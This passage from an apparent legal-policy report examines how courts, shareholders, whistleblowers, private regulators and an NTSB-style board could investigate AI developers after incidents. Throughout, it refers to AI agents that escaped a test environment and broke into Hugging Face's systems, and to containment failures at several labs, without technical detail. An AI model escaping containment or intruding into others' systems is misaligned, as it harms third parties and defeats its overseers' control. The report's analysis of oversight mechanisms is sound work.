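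Secrecy further delayed the findings. Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* describes passages that became public only in September 2026. In one, the head of ChatGPT called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work.

A lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack would raise fewer privacy objections, because the logs record OpenAI's own agents, not its customers. But OpenAI would have stronger security objections, since others could learn from the logs how to break into computer systems.

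### Shareholders and Delaware law

Shareholders can sometimes see company records before they sue. OpenAI's main company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a shareholder inspect records for a proper purpose. Investigating suspected mismanagement is a proper purpose if the shareholder has some evidence of it. The company has five business days to answer a written demand, after which the shareholder can go to Delaware's Court of Chancery.

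In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder of Blue Bell Creameries used section 220 of Delaware's corporate law to get the board's minutes after three people died from eating the company's contaminated ice cream. The minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let him sue the directors for failing to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's most important risk. A shareholder in an AI company could similarly seek minutes to see whether its directors ever discussed agents escaping from tests.

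A shareholder using section 220 would probably get only board-level records. Amendments in 2025 restricted the ordinary inspection right to formal documents, such as minutes and the papers given to directors. To get anything more, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential. Few shareholders could obtain the agents' transcripts this way, and the company can impose confidentiality terms on whatever it hands over.

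Anthropic's planned share sale would let almost anyone become a shareholder. But people who buy shares after an incident normally cannot sue the directors over it, and a judge may refuse to let them inspect company records if such a suit is their only purpose.

### Experts, masters and monitors

Judges can also appoint investigators of their own, and settlements often create them.

| Investigator | Who chooses | Who pays | Who receives the findings |
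|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | The judge, often from names the parties suggest | The parties, in shares the judge sets | The parties, and the court if the expert testifies |
| Special master | The judge, after hearing the parties | The parties, or a fund in the case | The judge |
| Monitor under a criminal settlement | Usually the company nominates and the Justice Department approves | The company | The Justice Department and the company |
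| Assessor under an FTC order | The company, often with the FTC's approval | The company | The FTC and the company |

A neutral expert could tell a judge whether OpenAI's explanation of an attack fits the logs, and either side can question the expert under oath. A special master has more power, and can compel evidence for a hearing the judge assigns. In 1997 a federal judge appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master in the government's case against Microsoft over Windows, and asked him to propose findings on the facts and the law. An appeals court cancelled the appointment the next year because Microsoft had not consented and the judge had handed over the case's central questions. A judge could therefore more safely appoint a master to manage the search of an AI developer's logs than to decide whether the developer was at fault.

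A later settlement in the Microsoft litigation may be the closest model for AI. From 2002, a technical committee of three software experts checked whether Microsoft was obeying the resulting court judgment. The government side chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid them and gave them offices at its headquarters. They could read its source code and interview its staff, but the judgment barred anyone from using their findings as evidence in court, so government lawyers had to prove any violation with other evidence.

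Monitors' reports may never reach the public. The bank HSBC accepted a monitor in 2012 to settle a money laundering case, and a customer later asked a court to release one of the monitor's reports. A federal appeals court refused in 2017 because the report had played no part in any decision the trial judge had to make.

Outside assessments under FTC orders have had mixed results. A 2012 order required Facebook to hire an outside assessor of its privacy program every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, which concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from early 2015 to early 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data. A tougher order in 2019 gave the FTC a say in choosing the assessor and barred the assessor from relying mainly on what managers said. An AI settlement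 that copied the 2012 order would give the developer more control than Anthropic has kept over METR's findings.

### Private prosecutors

Experts and monitors report to someone else, who decides what to do. It is much more controversial for a private person to take over a case that belongs to the public.

If a developer defies a court order, a judge can usually fine the company until it obeys. This is civil contempt, and it doesn't require a prosecutor. To punish the company for past defiance, the judge needs somebody to prosecute it for criminal contempt, and the Justice Department may decline.

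In *Young v. United States ex rel. Vuitton et Fils* (1987), Louis Vuitton suspected several people of selling fake bags in violation of a court order. The judge appointed Vuitton's own lawyers to investigate and prosecute them, and the lawyers oversaw an undercover sting. The Supreme Court held that judges can appoint private lawyers to prosecute contempt, though they should ordinarily ask the Justice Department first. But the Court reversed the convictions because lawyers for an interested party cannot serve as prosecutors. Under that rule, a judge could not appoint Hugging Face's lawyers to prosecute OpenAI for hiding logs. Justice Antonin Scalia went further, saying that courts have no power to appoint prosecutors at all.

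The dispute arose again in the case of Steven Donziger, a lawyer who had won a multibillion-dollar judgment against the oil company Chevron in Ecuador. An American judge, Lewis Kaplan, found that Donziger had obtained the judgment by fraud and ordered him to give his computers and phones to a neutral expert for copying. Donziger refused. Federal prosecutors declined to take the contempt case, citing a lack of resources, so Kaplan appointed lawyers from a private firm to prosecute him. Another judge convicted Donziger in 2021.

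A federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction in 2022 by two votes to one. It treated the private prosecutors as inferior officers because the attorney general could supervise them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2023. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissented, arguing that the Constitution does not give judges the power to start a prosecution. The refusal set no precedent, so *Vuitton* remains the law. But a judge who wanted an AI developer's logs could avoid the dispute over appointing prosecutors by using civil contempt.

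### Whistleblowers who sue for the government

The False Claims Act punishes people who knowingly cheat the federal government out of money. It lets a private person, known as a relator, sue on the government's behalf. As Judge Willett (2026) explains in an opinion for the federal appeals court in New Orleans, the relator files in secret and serves the complaint only on the government, which has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the relator can continue alone. A losing company pays three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality* (2025) reports that the relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government takes over and 25 to 30 percent if it does not.

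In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor in Florida, sued her employer and others in the name of the United States, alleging that they had overstated how sick patients were to collect more from Medicare. Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case on September 30, 2024. Mizelle held that choosing whom to sue, what to argue and what evidence to seek on the government's behalf made Zafirov an officer of the United States, and that nobody with authority under the Appointments Clause had appointed her.

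Most other judges disagreed. Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) lists four federal appeals courts that had already rejected challenges to qui tam suits. The National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* adds that after Mizelle's ruling, all but one of the courts that decided the question rejected her view.

On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed her decision. It held that a relator does not hold a continuing position and so cannot be an officer. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that the role is temporary, ends with the case, brings at most one payment, and cannot be taken over by anyone else. The defendants pointed out that these cases can last for years, but the court thought length alone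 did not make the role permanent.

The decision also helps the government defend hiring a researcher to investigate a single AI incident. Arnold & Porter's *A Continuing Question* (2026) notes that the court compared relators to nineteenth-century customs experts and distinguished them from independent counsels, who could be replaced if they resigned. But if nobody else can take over the researcher's post, the investigation might end if the researcher quits.

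The court did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority. It sent two other arguments back to Mizelle: that the president cannot properly supervise relators, and that all executive power, including the power to sue for the United States, belongs to the president. Neither argument depends on how long a relator's job lasts. Justices Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett have shown interest in such challenges. For now, whistleblowers can sue in all three states. On November 10, Chenery (2026) still described the ruling as good law in *What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered*.

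A whistleblower could bring this kind of suit against an AI developer that sells to the federal government. The whistleblower would have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something that mattered to the government's decision to pay, such as how well the company had tested a model. In 2025 Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle a former employee's claims that it had sold federal agencies genetic sequencing machines with known security weaknesses. A developer might face a similar claim if it told the Defense Department that its AI agents could not get out of their test environment after its staff had watched them do so.

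The Hugging Face attack alone would not support a suit under the act, because it did not involve a request for federal money. The act also generally blocks suits based on facts already in the news unless the relator has independent knowledge to add, so someone who had only read about the attack would struggle to bring one. The most likely whistleblower is an employee who saw both the safety records and the promises in the contract.

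Even then, the government could have the case dismissed. Willett's opinion, issued on November 13, upheld the dismissal of a whistleblower's suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government had argued that her claims were weak, conflicted with public health policy and would burden it with discovery. An administration that relied on a developer's models could make a similar argument.

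## Can Congress give a private body power to investigate AI developers?

Congress can give a private body a large role in investigating AI developers, but a federal agency probably has to control any decision that binds the developers. The question became practical in the summer of 2026, when AI executives and the Trump administration considered a private regulator for frontier AI.

### The plan for an AI version of FINRA

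The model for the plan is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit corporation that polices stockbrokers in the United States under SEC supervision. Brokerage firms fund it, and nearly all of them must join. Such bodies can investigate their members, judge violations, impose fines and shut firms out of the market (Cato Institute, 2026). FINRA has no subpoena power, but its rules require members to hand over records and testify, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.

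Thomas (2026) says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he first proposed such a body for AI in April, and that Google adopted the structure in a June policy paper. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own version on July 14. He suggested that AI companies fund the body and that independent technical experts sit on its board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any model distributed in the United States.

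Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman among the proposal's supporters. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a body under the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan. Bessent has since sounded warier of the industry, telling a House committee in September that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture," according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

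The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies planned to set up a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Such a body could investigate only companies that consented. It might also need a new law, because competitors who set rules together can face antitrust claims, as Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) points out. Thomas thinks the president could use the Defense Production Act to protect a voluntary body from such claims until Congress acts.

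A body with compulsory membership would be much more useful after an incident. If it worked like FINRA, it could order OpenAI to produce the agents' logs and make its staff available for questioning, and OpenAI could lose its right to release models if it refused. It could not compel Hugging Face or METR in this way, because neither would be a member.

FINRA's record suggests that a private body investigating AI developers might not use its powers aggressively. Kahn cites the consulting firm SLCG, which found that FINRA never applied its "restricted" label for high-risk firms in the first year it could, although SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved it.

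### The private nondelegation doctrine

The private nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can hand government power to people outside the government. It began with a 1935 law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of most miners, fix maximum working hours for the whole industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down that provision because it let some companies regulate their own competitors.

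Congress tried again in 1937. This time boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld the new arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission, and the commission set the prices.

A much later dispute concerned Amtrak, the passenger railroad. A 2008 law required Amtrak and a federal agency to write performance standards together, and freight railroads that delayed Amtrak's trains could face an investigation. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2013 that Amtrak was a private company and so could not help write regulations. The Supreme Court reversed in 2015, holding that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose because the government owned most of its stock, chose most of its board and set its goals.

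In 2016 the D.C. Circuit still held that the law violated due process, because Amtrak competes with the freight railroads for use of the tracks and could use government power to favor itself. A body run by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have a similar problem if it could investigate a smaller rival. Thomas would reduce this risk by giving independent members a majority on the board.

The Supreme Court again considered the role of a private body in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private nonprofit estimates how much telephone companies must pay into a fund for rural and low-income service, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses its figures to set the charge. The challengers argued that the FCC simply approved whatever the nonprofit proposed. The Court upheld the system 6–3 because the nonprofit only advised and the FCC made the final decision.

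### Investigations and penalties by private bodies

The coal and telephone cases were about rules and prices. Courts have had more trouble with private bodies that investigate and punish.

FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, for allegedly disobeying an earlier order about the fees it charged customers. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and Alpine would probably have gone out of business in the meantime. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that expelling Alpine before SEC review likely violated the private nondelegation doctrine. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to seek review had run out, but it let FINRA continue its hearing. A private AI regulator could likewise question OpenAI and hold a hearing, but it probably could not take OpenAI's models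 off the market until its supervising agency had reviewed the decision.

The law on horse racing bears more directly on investigations. In 2020 Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under FTC supervision. A federal appeals court in New Orleans struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress then gave the FTC that power, and the court upheld the rulemaking system in 2024.

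The New Orleans appeals court still rejected the system of enforcement, because the authority decided for itself whom to investigate, whose records to subpoena, whose premises to search and whom to sue, and the FTC could review a penalty only afterwards. Appeals courts in Cincinnati and St. Louis largely upheld the same law, reasoning that the FTC could use its rulemaking power to control the authority's enforcement. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the 2024 rulings from New Orleans and St. Louis and told both courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. The order did not cover the 2023 Cincinnati ruling.

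Taken together, the cases suggest that a private body may help to regulate if an agency keeps real control. The agency needs to approve each rule and may also need the power to rewrite it. It also needs a chance to review any severe penalty before it takes effect. It is unsettled whether the agency must also control each demand for evidence.

If Congress created an AI regulator of this kind, it could avoid that question by having the commerce secretary approve every demand. The private staff would draft the demands and study the responses, much as FTC staff do for the commissioners. This would slow investigations somewhat, but much less than a lawsuit over the whole system would.

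### The auditors' board

A private body that stays within the working rule may still have to satisfy the Appointments Clause, which Congress cannot avoid just by setting up a corporation. The best example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Congress made the board a nonprofit corporation and declared that its members were not government officers. But every accounting firm that audits public companies had to register with the board, which could inspect the firms, open formal investigations and impose penalties of up to $15 million. The SEC chose the board's five members.

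The board inspected Beckstead and Watts, a small accounting firm in Nevada, published a critical report and began a formal investigation. The firm and the Free Enterprise Fund, a nonprofit to which it belonged, sued to stop the board. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), both sides agreed before the Supreme Court that the board was part of the government and that its members were officers of the United States. The Court therefore did not have to decide either point, but it assumed both throughout its reasoning.

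The SEC could dismiss board members only for serious misconduct, and everyone in the case assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court held that these two layers of protection together gave the president too little control, so it struck down the board members' protection but let the board continue. Once the SEC could dismiss board members at will, they were inferior officers, and the SEC could appoint them as the head of a department. Beckstead and Watts won its main argument, but the board could keep investigating the firm.

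An investigated developer could bring the same kind of challenge against an AI regulator. Congress could prepare by copying the part of the accounting board's structure that survived and letting the commerce secretary, whom the Senate confirms, appoint and dismiss the members of the regulator's board. The secretary's control would make the regulator lawful but also less independent.

Thomas's design does nearly the opposite. He wants only the board to be able to remove its members, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. He also suggests the statute might name the first independent members. If a court decided the board was really part of the government, both features would be legally vulnerable, the second because *Buckley v. Valeo* does not let Congress choose officers.

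### The argument that FINRA is unconstitutional

The Washington Legal Foundation, a law firm and policy center that promotes free markets, thinks an AI regulator modeled on FINRA would be unlawful because FINRA itself is unlawful. *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner and Vacatur* (Andrews and Morgan, 2026) sets out the argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, in which William Kielczewski is asking the D.C. Circuit to overturn an SEC order that upheld FINRA's discipline against him. The court had not scheduled oral argument when the foundation filed its brief on July 22.

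Andrews and Morgan first argue that FINRA is a government agency in all but name. The SEC can change or veto any of FINRA's rules. FINRA enforces federal law at Congress's direction, and it can end a broker's career. Andrews and Morgan add that Congress cannot escape the Constitution "by simply resorting to the corporate form," quoting *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), in which the Supreme Court let an artist bring a free speech claim against Amtrak.

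This is probably the weakest step. In *Lebron*, the Court relied on the government's permanent power to appoint most of Amtrak's directors, but the SEC does not appoint FINRA's directors. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the Court also contrasted the accounting board, which it called "Government-created" and "Government-appointed," with private self-regulatory organizations in the securities industry.

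Andrews and Morgan argue that FINRA uses executive power because it runs a licensing system, examines brokers and investigates violations of law. They distinguish this from investigating to help Congress write laws, which they treat as legislative power. This distinction helps anyone who wants a private group to find out why an AI agent escaped, because a group that only reported to Congress would be using what they treat as legislative power.

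If FINRA is governmental and executive, its senior people must be officers. The brief has stronger support for this point. Judge Justin Walker of the D.C. Circuit, writing separately in the *Alpine* litigation, called FINRA's hearing officers "near carbon copies" of the SEC judges whom the Supreme Court held to be officers in *Lucia*. No president, court or department head appointed FINRA's hearing officers.

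Last, Andrews and Morgan argue that FINRA does not qualify for an exception like the Federal Reserve's. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court treated the Fed as a special case because of the country's long history of independent central banking. Brokers have regulated themselves since 1792, but Andrews and Morgan say that the federal government had no part in that arrangement and that FINRA in its current form dates only from 2007. They warn that if FINRA is lawful, Congress could replace the FTC with a nonprofit "Federal Trade Corporation" and bring back the independent agencies that *Slaughter* ended.

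Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, applies the same reasoning to AI. He argues that an AI regulator that examined developers and enforced federal law would need properly appointed officers, which the proposals don't provide for. He does not deny that such a regulator might be good policy.

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the designers of such a body need to give an agency tight control over it, but Andrews and Morgan use the SEC's tight control of FINRA as evidence that FINRA belongs to the government. No appeals court has yet accepted their whole argument, and a ruling against FINRA would disrupt the regulation of the entire brokerage industry, which may make judges cautious. Congress would still take a real risk by building an AI regulator on this model before the D.C. Circuit decides Kielczewski's case. The argument does not threaten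 the voluntary body that the companies are planning, because that body would have no government power.

### Measuring risk and deciding what to do about it

*SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* argues that private bodies would not use government power if they only measured how dangerous a model is. Its author, Andrew Freedman, runs Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance and supports private verification. Under his proposal, competing organizations would test models under standards set by Congress or an agency and report to the federal testing center. Elected and appointed officials would decide how safe a model must be and whether to fine a developer or stop it. Freedman compares the testers to financial auditors and product safety laboratories.

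This is a good answer under constitutional law, and it fits *Consumers' Research*. It works less well if a law attaches automatic consequences to the measurements. If a developer could not release a model without a private tester's approval, the tester would in effect decide whether the model could be released. The members of the health panel in *Kennedy v. Braidwood* became officers in a similar way, when Congress required insurers to follow some of their recommendations.

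Freedman also hopes that a trusted set of measurements would be hard for any administration to ignore, but his plan would not force an administration to consider them. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 without waiting for agreement on how dangerous they were.

That episode is central to a different argument for private auditors, made in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026). Wilf-Townsend recounts that the department gave its order on a Friday evening and, by Anthropic's account, did not explain the security concern in detail. Earlier in the year, the defense secretary had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over contract terms, but a federal court blocked the designation. Wilf-Townsend argues that private auditors would be better insulated from such pressure because officials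 would deal with them only occasionally, when granting or reviewing a license, and could not dismiss them by letter. Auditors could also give the public an expert account to compare with the government's. He does not claim that auditors would or should be fully independent.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Insulating auditors from politicians does little good if they depend on the companies they audit. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges this problem and points to an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*.

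Gujarat required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. Researchers had independent teams repeat the measurements and found the audits nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from smokestacks, but the true figure was about 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

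The researchers then ran a two-year trial with the state's environmental regulator, covering 473 plants. They randomly placed about half under new rules and left the others under the old system. The new rules had several parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent teams rechecked a random sample of the auditors' readings.
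- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Because the trial made all the changes at once, it cannot show which one mattered most.

The experiment shows that clients can capture private auditors, and that the solution was to stop clients from choosing and paying them. It did not test whether politicians pressured the auditors. A similar system for AI developers would need someone to run the common fund and assign the auditors. If that person were a Commerce Department official whom the president could dismiss, some of the political influence that Wilf-Townsend wants to avoid would return. Random assignment would limit that influence, because the official could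 not easily send a friendly auditor to a favored company.

Rewarding accuracy would also be much harder in AI audits than in smokestack audits. The Gujarat teams could check a reading by measuring again, but nobody has an equally simple way to check an auditor's judgment that a developer's safeguards are adequate.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed plan before Congress is a House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It would have the Commerce Department license private verification organizations, roughly as Freedman recommends, rather than create a body like FINRA. Its requirements grow with the developer's size, measured over the previous three years.

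| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
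| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Also hire a licensed verification organization for continuous assessment |

The annual auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. The auditor has a right of access to the records, staff and systems needed for that. As in Illinois, the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

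The verification organization has the broader task of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It must report at least every six months and describe any important limits on its access. It sends each report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer cannot edit the findings first, whereas METR had to let OpenAI make redactions. The public would still get only a redacted version.

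Under the bill, a developer that withholds access from the verification organization could owe up to $1 million a day. The organization could not collect the money or issue an order itself, so it would have to refer the matter to the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general, who would go to court. The bill does not expressly penalize a developer for rejecting the organization's recommendations. If there were an imminent risk of catastrophe, only the commerce secretary could suspend a model, and disobeying the suspension could bring fines of up to $10 million a day.

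This division of powers fits the working rule well because the private organizations measure and recommend, while public officials decide. A new under secretary for AI security would license the organizations and write the rules. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, which is lawful if the official is an inferior officer.

The Gujarat results suggest a weakness in the bill, which would have each developer choose and pay its own verification organization. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and lets the under secretary order a further assessment to check earlier findings, similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But it does not provide for assigning verification organizations at random or paying them from a common fund.

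### The bill's powers after an incident

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the under secretary within 72 hours of learning facts that give them reason to believe one has occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The definition includes "loss of control" of a model and, unlike the main state laws, does not require that anyone was hurt. The bill does not define "loss of control", but the phrase probably covers agents that leave a test and break into another company's systems. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack by July 23 at the latest, three days after it linked its agents to the attack. A rival bill from Representative Ted Lieu covers only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not cover the attack, according to Broadband Breakfast's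 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Section 5(h) is the only provision of the FRONTIER Act that deals directly with examining a developer after an incident. It lets the under secretary order a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment, or order a licensed organization to prepare one, when that is necessary to monitor significant changes in risk. The organization could then use its ordinary rights of access. At OpenAI, it could have asked for the complete transcripts on the first day, questioned the staff who let the tests continue in June, and looked into the compromise of OpenAI's systems on July 19. All three were outside METR's control. The under secretary and the attorney general could also demand the unredacted report and the material behind it.

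The bill leaves several gaps for an investigator:

- It gives nobody a subpoena or the power to take testimony under oath, and it does not reach outsiders such as Hugging Face.
- It does not require a developer to preserve logs or keep the model available after an incident. The five-year retention rule for assessments covers only the reports and the material that supports them.
- Its right of access to "systems" might let an organization rerun a model, but the text does not mention experiments.
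- It does not let the under secretary order an extra assessment of a developer below the highest tier, even if that developer's model caused the harm.

The assessment would also cover whether the developer is managing catastrophic risk adequately, which is not quite the same question as why an incident happened. A good organization would probably need to find out why the incident happened to assess the developer's risk management, but the under secretary might have to insist on it.

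As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would displace much of the new law in California, New York and Illinois, though Alabama's investigation of OpenAI could continue. On November 19 Representative Lori Trahan, a lead sponsor, released a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was not yet public.

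The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House sent it to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The lead Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote on a combined AI bill in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control. Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership that month, is drafting his own bill on testing and audits.

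## Could an accident investigation board for AI be independent of the president?

Congress could not make an AI accident board independent of the president if the board enforced the law. It might be able to if the board only investigated and reported, because the Supreme Court left that question open in June 2026. The usual model for such a board is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that finds out why planes crash and trains derail.

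### How the transportation board works

The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made it a separate agency in 1975 so that it could freely criticize the department's own safety regulators. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the president nominates five members for five-year terms and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party, and at least three must have relevant technical experience. The statute lets the president dismiss a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

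When a plane crashes, the airline must, without waiting for an order, preserve the wreckage and its records until the board takes charge of them. Investigators who show their credentials and a written notice can enter the site, inspect the company's records and facilities, and test the parts. The board alone decides how to run each test, who carries it out and who may watch. It can subpoena documents and witnesses and ask a federal judge to enforce a subpoena.

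An AI board with similar powers could have made OpenAI preserve its logs from the moment it learned of the Hugging Face attack. It could also have rerun the research model, which METR could not do. But it might have needed a warrant to enter OpenAI's offices. In *Marshall v. Barlow's*, the Supreme Court made an exception to the warrant requirement for industries with a long tradition of close government supervision, which aviation has and AI does not.

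The NTSB has only about 400 employees, so it borrows experts from the companies involved. It can name the airline, the manufacturer and a pilots' union as "parties" to an investigation, and their engineers then work under the board's lead investigator. The parties cannot send lawyers or anyone who represents an insurer. RAND researchers who studied the board in the late 1990s warned that this creates conflicts of interest, because the companies supplying the experts often expect lawsuits over the crash. An AI board would have the same problem with OpenAI's engineers, but it could also name Hugging Face as a party and hire METR to check their work.

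At the end of an investigation, the members vote on the probable cause and publish a report. They cannot fine anyone, ground a plane or change a rule. The transportation secretary must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days but can reject them. The NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) reports 74 findings and 50 recommendations from the board's inquiry into the January 2025 collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner near Washington. One simulation indicated that a better alert system would have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact. When a House bill fell short of the recommendations, the NTSB published a side-by-side comparison of the two, but it could not make Congress adopt the rest.

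The statute also bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Companies and witnesses may speak more openly if the report can't be used to decide who pays. The rule also prevents jurors from treating the board's opinion as an official verdict. Victims can still use the investigators' factual reports, which courts generally admit.

### Crashes involving driver-assistance software

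The NTSB already investigates some AI failures because it can examine road crashes. In March 2018 a Tesla using Autopilot software steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The board found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and that a game on the driver's phone had probably distracted him. Tesla had been a party to the investigation, but the board removed it after the company published details of the crash without permission.

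The same month, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The board found that the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It also criticized Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of the human operator, who had been looking at her phone.

These investigations suggest that a transportation board can examine a company's software and its management. But the NTSB has no authority to investigate an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers unless the break-in causes a transportation accident.

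### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 to investigate accidental releases of dangerous substances from industrial sites. Like the NTSB, it has five members whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Its statute does not require a balance between the political parties. The board can enter sites and issue subpoenas but cannot punish anyone, and its conclusions, like the NTSB's, are inadmissible in damages suits.

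The Chemical Safety Board has had more trouble getting evidence than the NTSB. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the rig's owner, Transocean, argued that the board had no authority over the accident and refused to comply fully with its subpoenas. A federal appeals court ruled for the board in 2014, and the board published the final volumes of its report in 2016. An AI board could face similar delays if its statute did not clearly cover incidents inside a developer's own test systems.

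The chemical board has also been short of money. Its statute requires it to investigate any release that kills or seriously injures a member of the public, but the Government Accountability Office found in 2008 that the board investigated only a small share of the accidents the law covers. In 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to stop funding it.

### The Arnold and Llerena proposal

In September 2026 Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal body for AI incidents modeled on the NTSB. As quoted by Common Dreams, they argue that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that its only examiners so far had OpenAI's consent. Their proposal has five main parts:

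- An investigation would open only after a clear trigger and would stay within the incident.
- The body could compel documents and testimony, and its staff could examine the systems involved.
- It could bring in outside experts such as METR.
- Some confidential information would have protection by statute.
- One agency would have priority, so that a developer did not face several investigations of the same facts.

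These powers would have covered most of what METR lacked. But Arnold and Llerena proposed the body in a newspaper article, and the quoted parts leave out how its leaders would be appointed or removed and what would trigger an investigation. If the trigger were deaths or a billion dollars in damage, as in most of California's reporting categories, the body could not have investigated the Hugging Face attack.

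A board's permanent staff would probably have had enough incidents to investigate in 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious containment failures within weeks of one another.

### Other bills on AI incidents

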